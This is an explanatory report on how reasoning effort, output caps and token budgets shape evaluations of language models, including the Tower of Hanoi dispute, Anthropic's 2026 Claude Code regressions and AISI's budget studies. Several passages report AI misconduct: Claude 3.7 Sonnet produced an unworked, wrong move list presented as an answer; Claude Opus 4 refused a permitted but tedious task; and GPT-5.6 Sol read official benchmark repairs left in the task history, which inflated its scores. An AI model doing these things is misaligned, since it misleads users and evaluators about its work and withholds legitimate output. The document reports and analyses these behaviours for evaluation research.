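*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, July 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. It had most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. These results show that a long list of moves is not always an obstacle, and that a puzzle with more pairs can be easier. Gemini 2.5 Pro was newer than the models Apple had tested, so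 the results do not show that those models could have done the same.

### Apple's answer

The revised paper gives three reasons why output limits did not cause the Tower of Hanoi failures:

- The collapse began at seven and eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Such lists are far below the limit.
- The first wrong move came early. At eight disks, it typically came around move 40 of 255, and at ten disks within about the first 100 of 1,023.
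- The results no longer depend on the largest puzzles, because the researchers removed all cases above 12 disks.

The early mistakes are the strongest of these points, because if the output cap had cut off a correct list, all the moves before the cutoff would have been right.

Shojaee and colleagues also checked whether random token choice caused the failures, since one unlucky token can spoil a long list of moves. They reran DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of zero, which removes the randomness, and it did slightly worse, failing completely at eight disks instead of nine.

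### Which explanation fits at which size

A model could fail the puzzle because its output was truncated, because it shortened its work, because it made mistakes following a method it knew, or because it didn't know the method. The follow-up experiments support different explanations at different puzzle sizes.

| Explanation | 7–8 disks | 9–11 disks | 12 disks | 13 disks or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
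| The output limit cut the response off | No | Unlikely | Possible | A full list does not fit in 64,000 tokens |
| The model shortened its work | No direct evidence | Yes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Likely | Likely |
| The model made mistakes in a long sequence | Yes | Yes | Probably | A test with this limit cannot show it |
| The model did not know the method | Unlikely as the main cause | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

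In October 2025, Su, Marques and colleagues repeated the test with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens (*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*). No response reached the limit, so none was truncated, but the models' success rates fell to nearly zero. The researchers ran each test only once, so the exact number of disks at which each model failed is uncertain.

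Dellibarda Varela and colleagues avoided long outputs in another way. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, then started a new request from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size, it still failed consistently from about eight disks. Truncation therefore explains essentially none of the collapse at seven or eight disks. But Apple's original results above 12 disks are almost no evidence about the ability of models with a 64,000-token limit, since even a perfect solver would have failed.

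The most direct evidence that models shorten their answers comes from Lawrence Chan, who reproduced part of the experiment for *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand and gave the correct algorithm. It then produced a wrong list of moves in the requested format without working them out. Claude Opus 4, in Anthropic's chat app, called the ten-disk puzzle "extremely tedious and error prone" and refused to write the list.

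This could explain why Apple saw reasoning become shorter on larger puzzles. It also weakens Apple's argument from early mistakes at these sizes. The simulator would record an early wrong move whether the model worked carefully and slipped or hurriedly wrote a list without checking it. Chan suggests that training could encourage the second behaviour, because a model that learns to write code rarely gains anything by carrying out hundreds of steps itself.

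However, Chan describes this behaviour only for puzzles with nine or more disks, after the collapse had begun, and gives no count of how often it happened. The expected length of the answer may not fully explain the shorter reasoning. In the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, tokens per request also fell on the largest puzzles, although each request asked for only part of the solution.

**Mistakes in a long sequence.** In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) kept the puzzle at ten disks and varied the length of the answer by asking for only the first c moves. They labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would not help, and gave the models a simple rule for choosing each move. When the move's number is written in binary, the position of the last 1, counting from the right, shows which disk to move. Move 4, for example, is 100 in binary, so the third-smallest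 disk moves.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all became much less accurate as c grew, even with this rule. Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to small errors in attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. These errors build up over a long text until the model picks a wrong token. Their formula is

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

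Here r measures the size of the small errors, q is roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions, which are standard in statistics. When q is 2, the formula becomes

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

To see why the build-up matters, suppose a model solves 95 per cent of five-disk puzzles. The table compares two predictions for larger puzzles. The first assumes that every move has the same independent chance of being wrong, and the second uses the formula with q = 2.

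| Disks | Moves | Independent mistakes (% solved) | Errors that build up (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95 | 95 |
| 6 | 63 | 90 | 52 |
| 7 | 127 | 81 | 16 |
| 8 | 255 | 66 | 4 |

The second prediction is much closer to the sudden collapse Apple found. A sharp fall in accuracy therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has suddenly lost the ability to reason. But the formula has two adjustable values, and other causes could produce a similar curve. The formula fitted most of the eight tasks Raju and Netrapalli tried, but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition.

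In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the method and the current position and asked for one move at a time. On puzzles of up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8 per cent on any one move. Asking for moves separately was generally more reliable than asking for the whole solution in one response.

Even rare errors can ruin a long solution if nothing corrects them. At an error rate of 1 per cent per move, a model would get all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle right only about 8 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at eight disks when it worked through the puzzle in parts. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw that failure as a limit on the model's thinking, but it could equally come from occasional mistakes that carried over into later requests.

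A program can remove most such mistakes by asking for each move several times and taking the answer with a clear lead. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this kind of voting to solve the twenty-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. Pushkin and Abbé found that voting helped less on Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles. On the larger boards, o4-mini got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time, so voting usually selected the wrong move.

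Apple's own results count against the explanation that the models failed because they didn't know how to solve the puzzle. If that were the cause, giving them the method should have helped, at least at seven or eight disks, but it didn't. The programs that Opus and Lawsen collected also suggest that the models knew the method, although the models could have reproduced the code from memory because the Tower of Hanoi is a common textbook exercise.

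A model that knows the method from the starting position may still be unable to choose a move halfway through. Su, Marques and colleagues connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1, without their reasoning modes, to a simulator that rejected illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one. The models no longer had to keep track of the disks, but they failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole list of moves at once. They often returned to earlier positions and repeated the same moves. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns, the pair also made long series of legal moves without getting closer to a solution, and began to struggle at only four disks. In these set-ups, the models may have lost track of the plan as well as making slips.

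### What counts as reasoning

Part of the dispute is about what the puzzle should measure. Shojaee and colleagues did not let the models run code because they wanted to test whether a model could follow logical steps by itself. They compare this to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, even though software could give the answer at once. Chan would write a program instead, and admits to being almost certainly unable to write out 1,023 moves without errors. Chan thinks a model that looks for an alternative to working through thousands of steps is, if anything, showing good judgement.

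Asking a model to list the moves tests whether it can carry out a long procedure reliably without help, which matters if a product gives it no tools, while asking for a program tests whether it can state the procedure. Apple's results are good evidence that the models of early 2025 became unreliable at listing the moves once the puzzle had about seven or eight disks. They are weak evidence for a general limit on reasoning, because the same models could often describe the correct method for puzzles they failed to solve move by move.

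## Reasoning settings in commercial products and the Claude Code changes of 2026

In the Tower of Hanoi tests, Apple's researchers switched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on or off. Users of commercial models in 2026 can usually choose a level of reasoning effort instead, and the model adjusts how much it reasons within that level. Many users never change the level, so they get the company's default. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default in its programming tool Claude Code, and users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent.

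### From an instruction to a setting

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written when o3 and o4-mini were current, advises developers not to use chain-of-thought prompts with reasoning models. These models already reason internally, so "think step by step" is unnecessary and sometimes makes results worse. OpenAI gives no figures, but the advice fits Meincke and colleagues' measurements, which showed changes of about three points in either direction for reasoning models.

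In its current guide, OpenAI recommends stating the goal, the constraints and the required output without prescribing every intermediate step. Developers set the amount of reasoning separately, on a scale from "none" through "minimal", "low", "medium", "high" and "xhigh" to "max". Each model offers only some of these levels, and the default varies too. OpenAI suggests using "xhigh" only if a developer's own tests show a clear benefit.

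The strongest models no longer let developers turn reasoning off. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request that sets the effort to "none", so developers cannot use the setting to get a direct answer for comparison. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a "pro" mode, which does more work per answer at any effort level, so the label "high effort" does not fully describe how a score was obtained unless the mode is also given.

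Anthropic describes its levels by how readily Claude thinks, its word for the trained reasoning stage:

| Effort level | Claude's thinking |
|---|---|
| Low | As little as possible, and none on simple tasks |
| Medium | Moderate, sometimes none on simple questions |
| High (default) | Almost always, and deep on complex tasks |
| Xhigh | Always, with long exploration |
| Max | Always, with no limit on depth |

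Claude decides how much to think separately for each request. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a simple factual question may get an answer with no thinking, while a multi-step mathematics problem in the same conversation gets deeper reasoning. A test run at low or medium effort can therefore mix reasoned and direct answers, and an evaluator has to count the responses that contain thinking to know the proportion of each.

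The wording of a prompt still affects whether Claude thinks before answering. Adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message encourages thinking, and "Answer directly without deliberating" suppresses it. Anthropic recommends adjusting the effort level first, because a prompt's effect can depend on its exact words. It also recommends testing any such prompt on real requests before relying on it.

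The effort setting reaches Claude partly as text, because Anthropic's software writes the level into the prompt. The software can store a conversation it has already processed, which makes the next request cheaper and faster, but changing the level alters the prompt and makes the stored copy unusable. Asking for more or less thinking in the newest message leaves the earlier text unchanged, so Anthropic suggests doing that when only a few turns need the adjustment.

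Other developers use different methods. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow effort words in its instructions, while Qwen3's software interrupts the reasoning when it reaches a set budget. Kimi K3's developers penalised it during training for exceeding a token budget on each problem. A "high" setting may therefore mean something entirely different from one model to another.

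The effort level recorded in a log can also be wrong. On newer models, OpenAI lets developers change the effort partway through a conversation, but each response still lists the level set in the original request. A log may therefore show "low" for responses that the model produced at "high".

### Responses with reasoning but no answer

When hidden reasoning uses up the whole output cap, the user pays for the reasoning but sees no answer. OpenAI's interface then returns the status "incomplete" with the reason "max_output_tokens", while Anthropic's returns "max_tokens", its usual stop reason for a truncated response.

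Neither value shows by itself whether the response contains part of an answer, so a program also has to check for visible text. OpenAI's example requests a short program at medium effort with a cap of 300 tokens. If the response is incomplete and has no visible text, the example code reports that the model ran out of tokens during reasoning.

An example from Anthropic's documentation shows how little of the output may be visible. The usage record for one response lists 348 output tokens, of which 312 were thinking. That leaves about

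348 − 312 = 36 tokens

for the answer, so almost 90 per cent of the output was reasoning. Suppose a developer saw only those 36 tokens and set a cap of 100, nearly three times the length of the visible answer. If the model reasoned in the same way again, it would reach the cap less than a third of the way through its thinking. The developer would pay for 100 output tokens and get no answer. A cap of 330 would leave room for only the first 18 tokens of the answer.

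The visible text can also mislead because Claude's interface may show only a summary of the thinking or none of it. Anthropic charges for the full thinking in both cases, so a developer choosing a cap needs the token counts in the usage record.

Developers can prevent truncation by raising the cap or lowering the effort. Anthropic advises raising the cap if the truncated responses needed their reasoning. If the model was thinking too much about easy requests, it advises lowering the effort, which also saves money. An evaluator who wants to keep the effort level fixed can only raise the cap, since lowering the effort changes what the test measures.

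OpenAI advises developers to start by reserving at least 25,000 tokens. They can adjust this amount once they know how many tokens a task needs.

The effort setting only guides how much the model reasons, so it cannot replace the cap. The cap is firm, but it applies to a single request. An agent that calls tools makes a new request after each result, and each request has its own cap, so the total for the task can be many times a single cap.

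### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is an agent that reads and edits a user's programs and runs commands. On 23 April 2026, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code's quality, Anthropic traced the problem to three product changes. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates and causes, whereas OpenAI never published what had changed in GPT-4 in 2023.

| In effect (2026) | Change | Motive | Measured loss |
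|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default effort of medium instead of high | Shorter waits and lower token use | "Slightly lower intelligence", no figure |
| 26 March to 10 April | Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning, caused by a bug | Cheaper and faster return to idle sessions | No figure |
| 16 to 20 April | Instruction to write less | Fewer output tokens | 3 per cent on one evaluation |

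Anthropic set Claude Opus 4.6 to high effort by default when it added the model to Claude Code in February. The model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and it used up users' token allowances quickly. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. Anthropic therefore made medium the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and explained the change in a message inside the product.

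Anthropic had therefore seen the loss in its tests and judged it acceptable, but it underestimated how much the loss would matter to users. After the complaints, it made the setting more prominent and brought back "ultrathink", which users can type in a prompt to request more reasoning, but most users stayed at medium. On 7 April it restored high effort as the default. Opus 4.7, released later that month, defaulted to xhigh.

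Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made an edit or ran a command. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the stored copy of the conversation had expired, and the software had to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to remove old reasoning once at that point to reduce the number of tokens.

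Because of a bug, the software kept removing Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. If a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared. Claude continued to act with less and less record of its reasons. It became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Each deletion also changed the conversation, so it no longer matched the stored copy. Anthropic believes this is why some users used up their allowances unusually fast.

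Written reasoning steps help a model only while they remain in its context. The bug removed Claude's steps after it had generated them and the user had paid for them, and a higher effort setting would not have restored them.

The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, a condition few tests would reproduce. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One changed how the program displayed thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. It later had two of its own models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

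Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which Anthropic says makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. When the company released the model on 16 April, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every request. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail.

After several weeks of testing found no loss, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time to see what each did. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Renze and Guven's request for concise steps had also shortened responses with little overall loss, but it caused a clear loss on one kind of task. A narrow set of tests could easily miss a loss like that.

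The 3 per cent figure is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic does not give the number of questions or a margin of error, and when an evaluation is picked from a large set because its score fell, the fall may be partly chance. The score fell for both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic also attributes the loss in coding quality to the prompt line combined with other prompt changes, so the figure does not measure everything users noticed.

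The complaints were hard to interpret because the changes affected different users at different times. Two of the changes overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and none was active between 10 and 16 April. Anthropic says that the reports at first looked like normal variation in feedback, and that its own use and tests did not reproduce the problems.

None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API. An evaluator who tested Opus 4.6 through the API at high effort in late March would have found nothing wrong, but that result would not have applied to the product most Claude Code users had. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and release risky changes gradually.

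### Tasks gained and lost at higher effort

Anthropic reversed its default because users preferred more reasoning, but higher effort does not improve every result. In October 2026, Sun and colleagues reported testing eight models at several effort levels on four benchmarks: the AIME mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond and two sets of tasks for software agents. The output cap was 128,000 tokens on AIME and GPQA Diamond, so truncation should have had little effect there.

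The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands.

| Model and test | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, AIME | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| Luna, Terminal-Bench | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| Sol, AIME | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
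| Sol, GPQA Diamond | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |

Higher effort usually raised the total. Luna's AIME score ranged from 25 to 97 per cent across effort levels on the same questions and prompt, so a score reported without the effort level would give readers very little information about the model. Sol had almost nothing left to gain on AIME beyond low effort.

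At a higher effort setting, a model can fail tasks it solved at a lower one, even when its total score rises. When Sun and colleagues raised an open model called Inkling from low to medium effort on GPQA Diamond, it solved 21 questions it had previously missed but failed 5 it had previously solved. On Terminal-Bench, Sol gained 5 tasks and lost 8 between high and xhigh, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

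Chance could explain that fall. The agents tried each task only once per level, and a model that solves a task half the time will often succeed in one run and fail in the next. If Sol had 26 such tasks and effort made no difference to them, then in a second run it would on average solve 6.5 that it had failed and fail 6.5 that it had solved, which adds up to the 13 changes observed. Thirteen such changes would split eight to five, or more unevenly, about 58 per cent of the time.

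Sun and colleagues checked this with published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks with four runs per task at each level. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower level and failed all four runs at the higher one. All five available models still lost tasks between every pair of neighbouring levels. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh.

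Four runs do not remove chance either. If a model has a 25 per cent chance of solving a task at both levels, it will solve the task at least once in four runs 68 per cent of the time and fail all four 32 per cent of the time. Such a task would therefore count as lost in

0.68 × 0.32 ≈ 0.22

or about one comparison in five. Sun and colleagues themselves found losses "at rates comparable to chance" and do not claim that higher effort makes any particular task harder. Their results do show that someone who runs a task once cannot count on a higher setting to solve everything a lower one would have solved.

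The evidence on cost is stronger. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of software repair tasks. On the tasks that Sol solved at every effort level, the mean cost rose from 27 cents at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. At xhigh, Sol made almost twice as many model calls, and each call processed a longer history. Turning reasoning off sometimes increased the cost. On agent tasks that Luna solved at every level, it made about four times as many calls at "none" as at "low" and cost 4.6 times as much.

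Effort also changed how the agents worked. The stored history of the original SWE-Bench Pro software contained the official repairs. Sol opened the official repair on 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 per cent at xhigh, and its score rose from 61.4 to 77.3 per cent. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol scored 59.1 per cent at both levels. The apparent gain from reasoning may therefore have come largely from finding the official repairs. But with only 44 tasks, the margin of error is about 14 points at each level. The benchmark also fails any run that costs more than five dollars, which can lower scores at high effort.

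Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if a check shows the answer is wrong. On Terminal-Bench, Sol succeeded on 88.6 per cent of tasks this way, against 83.0 per cent when always using the highest level tested, and the cost was 17 per cent lower. Part of the improvement comes from having a second attempt. On DeepSWE, two attempts at xhigh solved 79.9 per cent of tasks, against 76.8 per cent for one at low followed by one at xhigh, but cost about 60 per cent more. The method also needs a reliable check, which is easier to provide for a program than for most questions.

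### Gemini 3.5 Flash and the 20-step limit

Higher effort can also cause problems when the number of actions is limited. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 600 computer tasks in which other agents had supplied wrong or outdated information. In one kind of task, another agent reports that new software is working, but a dashboard shows that it is failing. The tested agent has to check the dashboard and undo the change. Most models were limited to 20 steps per task.

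| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed (%) | 13.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Tasks that reached the step limit (%) | 38.7 | 85.0 | 89.2 |
| Mean reasoning tokens per task | 3,900 | 8,800 | 8,800 |
| Cost per solved task | $6.75 | $37.01 | $39.54 |

At high effort, the model spent many of its steps rereading files and repeating commands, and it rarely changed anything. It wrote to a file about once every three tasks, while most other models averaged about one write per task.

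Doubling the limit to 40 steps raised the high-effort score from 3.0 to 13.0 per cent, so the step limit caused much of the fall. But the model needed twice as many steps to roughly match its low-effort score, and it still ran out of steps on 44 per cent of tasks. Lai and colleagues did not test the longer limit at low effort, which might have raised that score too.

Lai and colleagues tested ten models at several effort levels. Five did significantly better at high effort than at low, four showed no significant change, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse.

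The step limit also changed the ranking of newer models at high effort. With 20 steps, Gemini 3.7 Flash led Gemini 3.8 Flash by 20.3 to 12.8 per cent. With 40 steps, Gemini 3.8 Flash led by 29.2 to 27.2 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In the main results, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by 28.7 to 25.2 per cent, but GPT-6 Astra had 40 steps and Opus had 20. With 40 steps, Opus scored 27.0 per cent, which halves the gap.

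In *CaveBench*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between models on a test with no step limit. The models saw pictures from inside a device and had to work out which outside controls had produced six successive changes. From low to high effort, scores on 200 questions rose from 59.5 to 74.0 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and fell from 15.5 to 8.0 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Lin and colleagues suggest that more reasoning may lead a model to detect more details in a picture and then misinterpret them. The output cap could also have contributed. At both effort levels it was 8,192 tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol and 6,144 for Gemini, far below the 25,000 that OpenAI recommends for its own models. If a response ended without a usable answer, the researchers sent a second request at low effort, with a cap of 2,048 tokens. Some "high effort" answers may therefore have come from a short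 low-effort response. Counting these second requests at each level would show whether they explain Gemini's fall.

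## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with larger token budgets

An output cap limits one response, but an agent produces many responses while working on a task, so its evaluator also sets a token budget for the whole task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that commonly used budgets hide much of what recent agents can do on some benchmarks, but that extra tokens made almost no difference on others.

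A token budget usually counts input as well as output, and an agent rereads its history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the agent has read a total of about 1.3 million tokens after 50 steps and about 5 million after 100, although the history is then only 100,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of steps therefore uses about four times as many tokens. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that on the software repair tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a limit of 50 steps corresponds to about 473,000 tokens and a limit of 250 steps to about 16 million.

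### Failures that better elicitation would remove

By 2024, evaluators of agents treated step-by-step reasoning as a basic requirement. In its March 2024 guidelines, METR says that an agent under test should at least be able to reason in a chain of thought, use a command line and see the output, and manage tasks too long for its context window.

The evaluator then runs the agent on practice tasks, works out why it failed, and sorts the failures into three types:

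- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, an agent submits its answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left. The evaluator can correct the problem and rerun the task, even in the final test.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. An agent may misjudge how many tokens different approaches will take, sometimes guessing too high and sometimes too low. The evaluator tries to improve this on the practice tasks, but lets any such failures in the final test stand.
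- **Trade-offs** have a fix that helps on one task and may do harm on another. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but if it checked less it might make more mistakes elsewhere.

METR described these guidelines as informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three types are distinct. An agent may run out of tokens because the limit was badly chosen, its strategy was wasteful or the task was beyond its ability. Raising the budget is the simplest way to start telling these causes apart.

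### Models, benchmarks and budgets

McFadyen and colleagues tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They added earlier AISI results on cybersecurity, which brought the total to 12 models. The table shows how much the average score rose between the highest typical budget in published tests and the largest budget they allowed.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical published budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested (tokens) | Gain (points) |
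|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

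The "typical" budgets are partly estimates. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, of which 42 gave no token budget. For TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, they had to convert published limits on time or steps into tokens.

All six models ran at high reasoning effort. Two features of the set-up let them keep working for a long time:

- **Summaries of earlier work.** When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary and the software replaced the earlier steps with it. A run could then continue beyond the model's context window, at the risk of losing a detail.
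- **Repeated submissions.** The model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. After each one, the prompt invited it to refine the answer or try a different approach. If three or more answers in a row meant the same thing, the software ended the run.

In half the runs, the software showed the model whether each answer was right and ended the run at the first correct one. In the other half, it showed only that the answer had been saved. Each model had five runs per task under each condition.

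### Gains from 1 million to 10 million tokens

AISI's own summary, *More compute, more capability*, gives larger figures for software. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25 per cent. Raising it from 1 million to 5 million improved performance on Humanity's Last Exam by about 22 per cent. AISI does not say whether these figures are percentage points or relative gains.

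The software figures differ so much because they start from different budgets. The paper measures TerminalBench from 7.3 million tokens, after the models had made most of their gains. An evaluator who allows 1 million tokens per task may therefore greatly underestimate the models on these benchmarks, but raising a budget that is already 7 or 16 million would add little to their scores. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because the test used only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is between one and two problems.

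On HealthBench, all six models reached a plateau within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and a model answering a medical question has nothing to run. But the models also used little of their 10-million-token budget. When they got no feedback, every HealthBench run ended because the model kept giving the same answer. We therefore can't tell from the plateau whether a different set-up would get more from the same budget.

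The cybersecurity results rose the most. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covered an earlier test with the security company Irregular, reported that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate, so equal gains require more and more tokens. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens, which would be about six of the 71 tasks in the suite that McFadyen and colleagues used. All ten models tested on that suite were still improving at 50 million tokens.

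### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first

To see how many tokens a task needs, AISI took 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks and found the cheapest successful run by any agent on each. It then compared the token count with the time a skilled person would take. The relationship was roughly

tokens needed ≈ c × Tᵇ

where T is the human time, c is a constant and b is between 0.7 and 1.0. Because even the cheapest successes followed this pattern, AISI thinks the tokens reflect work that the task requires, and not just inefficient agents.

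Suppose a one-hour task needs at least 1 million tokens and b is 1, so the tokens needed rise in proportion to the task's length. A budget of 2.5 million tokens then covers tasks of up to two and a half hours. An agent that could do a ten-hour task with more tokens would fail it on this budget, while its results on tasks within the limit would stay the same. With 50 million tokens, the limit would be 50 hours. One of AISI's exercises, a 32-step task on a simulated company network, takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

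Individual tasks vary widely around the trend. AISI also illustrates the trend with round numbers: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise much faster than the fitted formula. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so if b is 1, the token count would rise by a factor of 2,400, from thousands to millions rather than billions. The round numbers are therefore a poor basis for setting a token budget.

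### Task length at 80 per cent success

Evaluators often summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success on a task from the time a human expert needs for it. The 80 per cent horizon is the expert time, not the agent's working time, at which the predicted chance of success is 80 per cent.

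This estimate depends heavily on the token budget. On AISI's cyber tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's 80 per cent time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the most capable models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

The budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving, because newer models gained more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, at 2.5 million, that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If a trend of that speed became 60 per cent steeper, the doubling time would be

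4.7 / 1.6 ≈ 2.9 months

Over a year, horizons would then grow about seventeenfold instead of sixfold.

The direction of these changes is better established than the exact numbers. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon seems to be an extrapolation. In that earlier analysis, AISI said it was impossible to calculate horizons without the 2.5-million-token cap because the models succeeded so often. The later analysis used a statistical method that limits extreme estimates.

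The 2-hour figure is probably a point on the fitted trend and not the limit of the best model, since Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six within that budget, and always solved the last one once AISI removed the cap. Some tasks that take people a long time evidently need far fewer tokens than that time suggests.

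### Longer work, more answers and separate attempts

A model can use a larger token budget to work longer on one answer, give more answers, or start afresh several times. McFadyen and colleagues measured additional answers and fresh starts separately. The first two columns of figures show how much success rose between the model's first answer and its best one. The last column compares one long run with ten short runs that together have the same budget. The ten runs count as a success if any of them is right.

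| Benchmark | More answers, without feedback (points) | More answers, told if right (points) | Ten short runs instead of one (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |

These gains overlap, so they cannot be added together. For HealthBench, which awards partial credit, this analysis counted any score above the median as a success. This is why HealthBench's gains look so large compared with the plateau.

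On Humanity's Last Exam, much of the gain came from telling the model whether its answer was right. The model needed 12 or 13 answers to get most of the benefit. A person allowed 13 answers to an exam question, and told after each one whether it was correct, would also score higher than someone with one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues excluded multiple-choice questions because a model could have tried each option in turn. They consider such feedback realistic where a program or a formal proof can be checked automatically, but less so for open expert questions.

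Even the scores without feedback are generous, because the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

Starting over helps only if each attempt has enough tokens to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, they needed 9 to 10 million tokens to do so, and three of the newest models still did better with one long run. By contrast, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that on open-ended tasks, agents in one long run improve quickly at first but eventually fall behind independent attempts with the same number of tokens.

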